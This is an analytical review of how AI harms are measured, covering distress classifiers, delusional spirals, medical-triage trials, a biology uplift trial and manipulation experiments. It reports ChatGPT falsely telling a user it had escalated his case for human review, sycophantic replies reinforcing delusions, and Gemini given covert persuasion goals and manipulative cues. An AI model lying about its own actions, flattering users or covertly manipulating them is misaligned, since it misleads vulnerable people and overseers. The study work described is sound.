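Counting users instead of messages raises the rate of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged that week. That is more than three times OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases and compares it to screening for a rare disease, but gives no figure for either.

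### Getting a better estimate

The usual remedy is to check the flags again with something slower and more accurate. Sharma and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discard irrelevant conversations before the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. If a second classifier as accurate as the first checked the 51,230 flags in the example above, it would keep 1,135 real cases and 2,496 false ones, raising the PPV from 2.5% to 31%. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, but if one mistakes a novelist's suicidal character for the novelist, the other may well do the same. Each stage also loses some real cases. In the example, the share of real cases found would drop from 87% to 76%, and Sharma and colleagues' first stage lost a little over 10% of the conversations they wanted to keep.

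People can review flags too, but there are rarely enough of them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. This is a serious problem if the aim is to help each person, but much less of one if the aim is to estimate a rate, because a random sample of flags is enough. If reviewers read 1,000 of the flags and find 25 real cases, then

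prevalence = share flagged × PPV / sensitivity = 5.1% × 2.5% / 87% ≈ 0.15%.

With only 25 real cases, the 95% range runs from about 0.10% to 0.22%.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure. In the example, the classifier misses 195 people among the almost 950,000 it didn't flag, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of nearly 5,000 unflagged people to expect to find one missed case. Teams therefore build enriched samples, in which they include many real or difficult cases. OpenAI tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem, partly because real ones are so rare. It warns that the error rates on these sets don't represent ordinary use.

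Sensitivity measured on an enriched sample applies to real use only if the cases in both are similar. The measured sensitivity will probably be too high, because obvious cases are easier to collect than subtle ones. The PPV doesn't apply to real use, because the team chose how common the cases would be in the sample.

Published error ranges usually leave out most of the uncertainty. McBain and colleagues give a range of 4.84% to 4.95% for their broader definition, which covers only the chance variation in which conversations were sampled. With 370 conversations checked, the classifier's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 97%, so false alarms alone could make up 3% to 8% of the collection. A useful range would include this uncertainty and be reported with a second estimate under a stricter definition. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting crises, requests for help in clinical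 terms, and emotional conversations in general as three separate tiers. This seems sensible, since a company needs to respond differently to each.

### What surveys add

Surveys tend to give much higher figures than logs. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of US adolescents and young adults, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least once. This is compatible with the figure of 0.21% of WildChat conversations, because someone who asked once among hundreds of questions about homework is included in the survey's 19.2% but barely raises the share of such conversations in the logs. Only 5.8% of those who had asked did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1% of everyone surveyed.

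Surveys also disagree. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England used chatbots for this purpose. Age could explain some of the gap with the US survey, in which use was highest among people aged 18 to 21. The wording of the question probably matters too. One survey of US teenagers found that 13% used AI for "emotional support", while another found that 52% regularly used it for "companionship".

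In the US survey, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it, which may be the survey's most useful result. Researchers couldn't learn this from logs, and doctors can't easily count patients who keep quiet. A safeguard that depends on a parent or doctor noticing the problem would miss many of these people.

OpenAI combined logs with a survey in a study of its spoken Advanced Voice Mode. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran 25 classifiers for emotional cues, such as pet names or signs of loneliness, over more than 3 million conversations, and received 4,076 responses to a pop-up questionnaire. (The abstract by Phang and colleagues on the MIT Media Lab's website gives more than 4 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being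 on ChatGPT* (2025) gives nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to count each time a classifier ran.)

The researchers compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on at least one day. Even among power users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. But the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in over half their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this group. Sampling heavy users is therefore another way to enrich a sample, though it would miss someone who turned to ChatGPT once, in a crisis.

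The researchers had both survey answers and suitable logs for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. The evidence is limited because these people chose to answer, and the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### Interviews, diaries and clinical records

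*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people, many of them from a support group, whose use of chatbots had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A model labelled all 391,562 messages. It marked 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking, and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as showing signs of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant.

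None of these figures measures prevalence, because the researchers chose people who had already come to harm. To show that sycophancy distinguishes the dangerous conversations, they would need the same count for heavy users who were not harmed. If 80% of the messages those users received were also sycophantic, the figure would be little evidence of a link between sycophancy and harm.

The researchers interviewed many of the same people for another study, and journalists investigated some of the cases. The interviews and investigations confirmed events outside the chat that were described in the logs. This matters because someone in the middle of a delusion may not give a reliable account of their own life.

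An interview still relies on memory. In a diary study, people might note each evening how they slept, whom they saw and how long they used a chatbot, which could show whether bad nights came before or after long chats. But keeping a diary can change the habits it records.

Clinical records cover some of the most serious cases. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis, and that these patients may be especially vulnerable. The 61% is evidence of greater vulnerability only if first episodes are less common among the centre's other patients with psychosis. Clinical records include only people who reach a clinic, so they can't be used to calculate a rate among chatbot users.

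### One conversation of a million words

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him for about three weeks, over 300 hours of conversation. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the whole exchange with Brooks's permission. Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes what happened when Brooks realized the discovery wasn't real and said that OpenAI needed to know.

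ChatGPT wrote to him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and a few hours later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". But OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to request a human review and could not detect whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. The replies were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether the company had added the feature after he left.

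Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote again and received a general message about how models can make mistakes.

A classifier for suicidal or delusional messages would have missed all of this, because the failure was a false statement about the product, followed by a support desk that didn't recognize an emergency. Once a team knows about the failure, it can count it more easily than most harms in this field, because checking whether ChatGPT can contact a human reviewer doesn't require judging the user's state of mind.

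Adler also tried some of the classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had built for their study of emotional use. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI could have detected the problem but had not connected these tools to the rest of its safety work. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

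Adler's criticism is fair, but the base-rate problem applies here too. Testing the classifiers on a conversation known to have gone badly shows that they can catch such a case, but not how many harmless conversations they would also flag. That number could be large, since ChatGPT presumably agrees with users in many harmless conversations. Before relying on the classifiers, OpenAI would need to run them on a random sample of ordinary conversations of similar length.

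### Why logs can't show the cause

A count of distressed users in chat logs does not show whether the chatbot made them ill, because their distress may have started long before the chat. Among 800 million people, some would be suicidal in any given week even if chatbots had never existed. Others may turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, perhaps late at night when nobody else is awake.

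The study of voice mode shows how easily usage logs can be misread. Most of the classifiers for emotional cues fired three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones. But a parallel trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text showed no clear sign that a human-sounding voice draws people into an emotional relationship. It seems that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

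Following the same people over time doesn't always show whether a model caused a change in them. Phang and colleagues found a small group whose conversations became more emotional over the months, but couldn't tell whether the model or something in their lives, such as a bereavement, was responsible. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem explaining why moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in conversations on which users had left feedback. It rose particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but different kinds of people may have started leaving feedback, so they don't attribute the rise to the new models.

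Logs show what the model wrote. If a user says that intelligence agencies are following them and the model replies "CONFIRMED", as happened in some of the Claude conversations, the reply is bad regardless of where the belief came from. A company can fix such replies without knowing what caused the user's distress. To find out whether the fix helps users, it has to compare people randomly assigned to different versions of the model and ask them how they are doing.

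## Testing what people achieve with a model's help

Researchers can score the results of many tasks, such as whether someone with a bad headache chose the right kind of medical care, but they can measure some harms only by asking people how they are doing. The standard test for tasks they can score is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model so that they can attribute any later difference between the groups to the model.

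A trial of what people achieve with a model's help tests the person and the model together. Testing them separately would not predict the joint result, because the person decides what to tell the model, which suggestions to believe and when to stop asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises medical benchmarks for starting with a case that somebody has already written up. These benchmarks leave out history-taking, in which doctors draw out the relevant details from patients who often don't know what matters. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

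Many people now turn to a chatbot at this stage. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the first three's answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five options from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their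 choice. Most did this for two scenarios.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (all since superseded) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. This let them measure how much worse people with a model did than the model alone, and whether they did better than people without one.

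The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using the models, which still works out to fewer than half of the control group's answers.

The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. No group with a model had results significantly different from the control group's. Random guessing would have been right in 20% of cases.

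People did worse with a model only at naming conditions, which matters less than deciding what to do. Someone with a sudden, terrible headache who goes to hospital without knowing the cause is safer than someone who correctly suspects a brain haemorrhage and stays in bed. The models themselves were not very good at deciding what to do. Even if participants had been given the models' own answers and copied them, they would have chosen wrongly over 40% of the time.

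### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues searched each conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned. The model mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, an average of about 69%. This was about 26 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone. The share of participants who gave a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower, so the larger drop came after the model had mentioned one.

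To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One user given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two users described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told that user to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency in the model, but the second user had left out an important detail. Perhaps the model's failure was that it didn't ask how the headache started, as most doctors would have.

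The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose from the model's suggestions only slightly better than chance. A few judged the advice by how the model presented it, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some of this second loss may come from the scoring. Wrong conditions weren't penalised, so participants who copied out everything the model suggested would have scored about 69%, twice their actual score. Those who listed only the main reason for their decision lost marks even if they hadn't misunderstood anything. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't obviously explain why that group did better.

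Standard tests would not have predicted any of this. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while the people using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario. (Simulated participants, played by another model, did better than the real ones and were a poor guide to them.)

The trial's main weakness is that nobody in it was ill. Real patients can check where it hurts, and they have a stronger reason to keep asking than the £2.25 participants received. They may also be frightened, or in too much pain to type much. It is hard to say which of these differences would matter more.

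### Repeats and near-repeats

No one seems to have finished repeating the trial with models from 2026. The closest may be a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, which ended in July 2025 according to the registry entry reproduced in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared people using the model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, according to Veeva's trial directory, but its results don't seem to be public yet. Another trial, listed in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, is run from Lahore and was still recruiting in July 2026. It tests a structured chat interface meant to fix both the incomplete messages and the poor use of advice.

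There is already good evidence that the first problem can be fixed. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either the questions that doctors learn to ask or questions they chose themselves. These four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one, with no significant difference between the two ways of choosing questions.

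The underlying model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how it ran the conversation. However, accuracy was measured by whether the model's top five diagnoses included the one participants said a clinician had given them, and only 1,228 people reported a clinician's diagnosis. The trial did not score what participants concluded or did, so it doesn't show whether a better conversation would reduce the larger loss in the Oxford trial, which occurred between people receiving a good suggestion and making a decision.

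A newer Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), has a similar gap. It studied chatbots that help people get ready for a doctor's appointment. People who used the specially designed versions reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask more often than people who used an ordinary chatbot. But feeling prepared is weak evidence of being prepared, especially when people are surveyed straight after the conversation.

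### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had sent it 960 prompts for their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had played the symptoms down. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of the emergencies. It also recommended care in 64.8% of the cases that needed none, though it never told those patients to go to an emergency department.

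The 51.6% is 33 misses in 64 responses, which came from 16 versions of each of four cases. The cases cover two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis, each with and without test results. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In effect, the researchers sampled only two emergencies, and a different pair could have produced a very different figure. When they separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot didn't under-triage in any of 128 responses. The 51.6% result is good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

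According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI objected that people are meant to use the product in a conversation, adding details as they go, which a single prompt does not reflect. Ramaswamy and colleagues think their test was, if anything, generous to the chatbot, because real users give vaguer information than a doctor's written case. Both points seem right. Users leave out details, and a chatbot can recover some of them by asking questions, but in this test the prompt instructed the chatbot to choose a letter without asking any.

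Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much of the result came from this exam-style format. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 chose the right letter in 4 of 25 attempts and gave the right advice in all 25 when answering in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper, which reported only this first set of experiments, attributed the failures to the format and argued that natural messages restored the models' performance.

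The researchers then ran the original 60 cases through six models in four formats, and withdrew the general claim.

| Format | Answers in the acceptable range, all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answered in prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, answered in prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, answered with one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

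The format clearly affects the score, but on these cases the exam-style prompt produced the fewest missed emergencies and the most natural format produced the most, so the results don't show that ChatGPT Health would have passed a fairer test. The 50.0% doesn't confirm the original figure either, because every one of those misses was advice to see a doctor soon, often with an instruction to go to the emergency department if, say, a blood sugar reading was high. The two LLM judges that converted each answer into a letter scored the main recommendation and ignored such conditions.

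A doctor who reviewed two of these answers thought the advice appropriate and safe, but its safety depends on what the reader does with it. In the Oxford trial, participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. If someone reads "be seen today, or go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" and remembers only the first half, the effect is the same as under-triage.

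Neither study can settle this, because neither had any participants. The reply used messages that a model had rewritten in a patient's voice and a doctor had checked. The researchers sent each message on its own, with no follow-up, and used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary, describes both the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health study as testing what happens when patients enter their own symptoms, although no patients took part in the ChatGPT Health study.

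Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that a test can include the model's questions and still give every model the same replies. That would improve the test and be quite cheap. A trial designed like the Oxford one, but with people using ChatGPT Health, would also show where they decided to go for care.

One finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues is mostly unaffected by the dispute. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links people in crisis to a suicide helpline, and it appeared for only 4 of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 versions that described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results. Scoring whether the banner appeared doesn't require a four-point scale, and normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a helpline. The unusual prompt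 may have affected when the banner appeared, but a safety team could check that within a few hours.

### Uplift trials for misuse

In the Oxford trial, people got much less out of the models than the models could offer. That gap is a problem for helping patients, but it would be reassuring if people were trying to make weapons. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without one, and the term usually refers to harmful tasks. Models now outperform experts on several written tests of biology, so companies and governments want to know whether the models also help beginners do dangerous laboratory work.

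*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Each person worked alone on five laboratory tasks that stood in for a dangerous project, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

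The control group could search the internet, so the trial measured the models' marginal risk. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen dangerous requests. The trial therefore tested what the models could contribute if those safeguards failed, and provides little evidence of how well the safeguards work. All participants had four hours of training in using models before being split into groups, so unfamiliarity with chatbots was less likely to explain the result. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model. The researchers had also registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

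The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

Other results lean towards a small benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant. The largest was on one core task, which 68.8% completed with models and 55.3% without. This difference was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but that is weaker evidence because excluding the others partly undoes the random assignment. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with models than without. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4,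 with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial.

Progress through the steps is a more sensitive measure than completion, but it is less meaningful, because someone who gets stuck at the eighth step instead of the fifth has still not completed the task. With more than eight weeks, though, that person might get past the eighth step.

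Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models helped less, while those without access became surer that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Heavier use of the models was not associated with greater success on the one task common enough to analyse.

### What a null result can rule out

A study can find no significant difference between two groups even when a real difference exists. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call the gap significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. When very few people succeed in either group, even a large real effect can fail this test.

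Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed at a dangerous task unaided and 15% succeed with a model. Any safety team would want to know that the model triples the success rate. In a trial with 76 people in each group, researchers would expect about four successes without the model and eleven with it. With exactly those results, the test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for an improvement, would give a p-value of 5.01%. This is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers would have to report no significant difference.

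Because the counts would vary by chance, that test would miss the tripling in about 43% of trials this size. A two-sided test, which is more common and can also detect a worsening, would miss it in about 55%. The chance of detecting a real effect is called the power of a trial, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Reaching that with the two-sided test would take about 140 people in each group, or well over 400 if the model only doubled the success rate, from 5% to 10%.

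The trial Hong and colleagues ran had less statistical power than planned because the tasks were far harder than they had expected from consulting experts and running pilot tests. They had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, so about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Only 6.6% succeeded without models. At that rate, they calculate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

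The range of effects that fit the data is more informative. Completion with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% range runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. The upper end of the range matters more than the middle when the concern is catastrophic misuse, because overlooking a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Readers might reasonably focus on the middle if the study were testing a medicine.

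A team planning an uplift trial should therefore decide beforehand what size of increase would be unacceptable, then check whether the range excludes it. This trial is reassuring about the models it tested if the limit is a fivefold increase, but inconclusive if the limit is a doubling.

The same caution applies to the Oxford trial, which found no significant difference in how often people chose the right care. But it had 600 responses in each group and a success rate of around 43%, so it could have detected a much smaller proportional effect than Hong and colleagues could.

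### How long the results hold

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford researchers, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that regulators require for new medicines. The comparison is apt, except that a medicine stays the same after its trial. The Oxford team collected its data in the autumn of 2024, and the companies had replaced the models by the time it published in February 2026.

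How much newer models would change the result depends on what caused it. The models alone already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped people identify conditions. People would do better at this only if newer models asked better questions, as the interviewing chatbots in the Fitbit trial did, or presented their suggestions in a way that people acted on. Newer models have more room to improve the choice of care, which the tested models got wrong almost half the time on their own. A repeat today would probably find different numbers, but a high score on a medical exam would still not show that people using a model do as well as the model alone.

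The misuse trial's results will probably go out of date sooner. The models often got technical details wrong, which hindered participants, but Hong and colleagues note that newer specialized models make far fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles may last longer, such as not knowing what to ask or needing to watch somebody do a task before trying it. But people are also getting better at using models, and some may connect them to tools that take over part of the work. The researchers say their result may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case.

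The two results also become misleading in different ways as models improve. If models have improved since 2024, the Oxford trial understates how helpful they are, and someone who relies on it will be too cautious, whereas someone who relies on an old uplift trial will think models are safer than they are. A company therefore can't use a null result from mid-2025 to support releasing a much more capable model.

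A company could repeat the Oxford trial before each major release, because the scenarios and code are public and paying the participants cost only about £3,000. The misuse trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time in a specially equipped laboratory, so nobody will repeat it for every model. A shorter trial of the steps where the mid-2025 models failed to help people could show when to repeat the full trial.

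## Measuring how one conversation changes beliefs and choices

The Oxford researchers could mark their participants' answers because doctors had already agreed on the right ones. Most opinions, such as support for facial recognition, can't be marked right or wrong. When a chatbot changes people's opinions, researchers can only measure the size of the change and compare it with the change in a randomly chosen control group that didn't use the chatbot. The result therefore depends heavily on what the control group saw instead.

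### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, whose eight manipulative cues were described earlier, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. For policy, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. For finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. For health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions.

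- Told to manipulate: the model had a covert goal, such as winning the person over to the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Covert goal only: the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Cards: participants turned over six cards with short arguments and never spoke to a model.

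Conversations with the model lasted at least five exchanges. The control group's cards also favoured one side, so that group was exposed to persuasion too. The two conditions with a model represent different dangers. Someone might set up a chatbot to manipulate people, or a chatbot given a goal that looks harmless might manipulate people without being asked to.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. Those who had started on the opposite side counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint. Those who had started neutral or in agreement counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80.

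Participants could move a slider without committing to anything, so the researchers also asked them for a small action and a financial commitment. The action was either signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. For the financial commitment, participants could give up part of their bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement, or stake an extra bonus on their chosen funds. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told everyone this at the end.

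The study's published counts give these shares of participants with each outcome.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened opinion | 17% | 42% | 49% |
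| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened opinion | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy and finance, talking to the model changed opinions significantly more than reading the cards did. On health, the model was more effective than the cards only at getting people to change sides, and only when the researchers had told it to manipulate.

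### How to read an odds ratio

The study reports these results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p / (1 − p). An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's.

Suppose that 30% of people who read cards change their minds, compared with 45% of people who talk to a model. The odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 and 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. People who talk to a model are 1.5 times as likely to change their minds (45% / 30%), so reading the odds ratio as "almost twice as likely" would overstate the difference.

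If only 5% of the card readers had changed their minds, the same odds ratio would mean a smaller increase in percentage points. Their odds would be 0.053, and multiplying by 1.9 gives 0.10, a probability of about 9%. That is four extra people in every hundred, compared with 15 in the first case, so a reader needs the starting percentage as well as the ratio.

In the policy experiments, the odds ratio for donating was 1.25 when the model had instructions to manipulate, with a 95% range from 0.99 to 1.58. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, so the model may have raised donations noticeably or not at all.

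Odds ratios also depend on how persuasive the control is, which makes topics harder to compare. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective on finance and least effective on health. When the model was instructed to manipulate, the odds ratios for strengthened opinions were 4.76 on finance, 1.46 on policy and 1.04 on health. But the shares of people who strengthened their opinion after talking to that model were in the opposite order, at 49%, 56% and 59%. The control cards on finance persuaded hardly anyone, while those on health, written as reviews from a focus group, did about as well as the model. The researchers acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. Their conclusion is partly right, because finance still had both the highest odds ratio and the highest share of people for changing sides.

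The model also seems to have been worse at conversations about health than about policy. When it had only a covert goal, it scored 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable on health, compared with 4.32 on policy, and people found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions.

### More manipulation without more persuasion

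In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to use such cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Across all three topics, nine of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues therefore consider how often a model uses manipulative cues (its propensity) an unreliable guide to how well the manipulation works (its efficacy).

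Manipulation may still be effective and harmful. On policy, 49% of people changed sides when the model was given manipulative instructions and 46% did without them. The 95% range for that difference runs from roughly 3 points lower to 10 points higher with the manipulative instructions, and a 10-point effect would matter a great deal. The three significant differences were all on finance or health, and each time the model told to manipulate persuaded more people. The largest was on health, where 55% changed sides instead of 41%. The researchers counted manipulative cues only on policy, so we don't know whether the cues caused these differences. The instructions may also have made the model livelier, since people rated it as more knowledgeable on health.

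The share of replies with a cue also understates how many people saw one. If cues were spread at random, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one cue about 84% of the time at the 30.3% rate and 37% of the time at the 8.8% rate. The true figures are probably lower because cues are likely to cluster in some conversations. Still, many people in the milder condition may have seen at least one cue, so the two groups may differ less than they appear to from those rates.

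The researchers also analysed each cue separately. Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less, which might mean that certain kinds of pressure backfire. But this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With eight cues and four outcomes, there are 32 possible pairs, and one or two would look significant by chance. The model could also have pressed harder on people who resisted, in which case a cue would be associated with less belief change even if it was slightly persuasive for everyone. To test the effect of each cue, researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of the model, such as one that uses only guilt and another that uses only fear.

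### Differences between countries

All 12 outcomes varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other on only five of the 12 outcomes. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money, although fewer of them strengthened their opinions.

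Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence that results on manipulation from one country may not hold in another. That is probably true, but these comparisons don't test it directly, because they pool all three conditions, including the people who only read cards. Indian participants were more willing to sign a petition in general, but this doesn't show that the model had more influence on them. The policies and funds also differed between countries. A better test would compare the model's advantage over the cards between countries.

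### When the model takes the user's side

Gemini argued for a goal that the researchers had chosen, but a sycophantic model can do harm with no covert goal, by arguing for whatever the user already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a person's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the person. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still affirms what they did.

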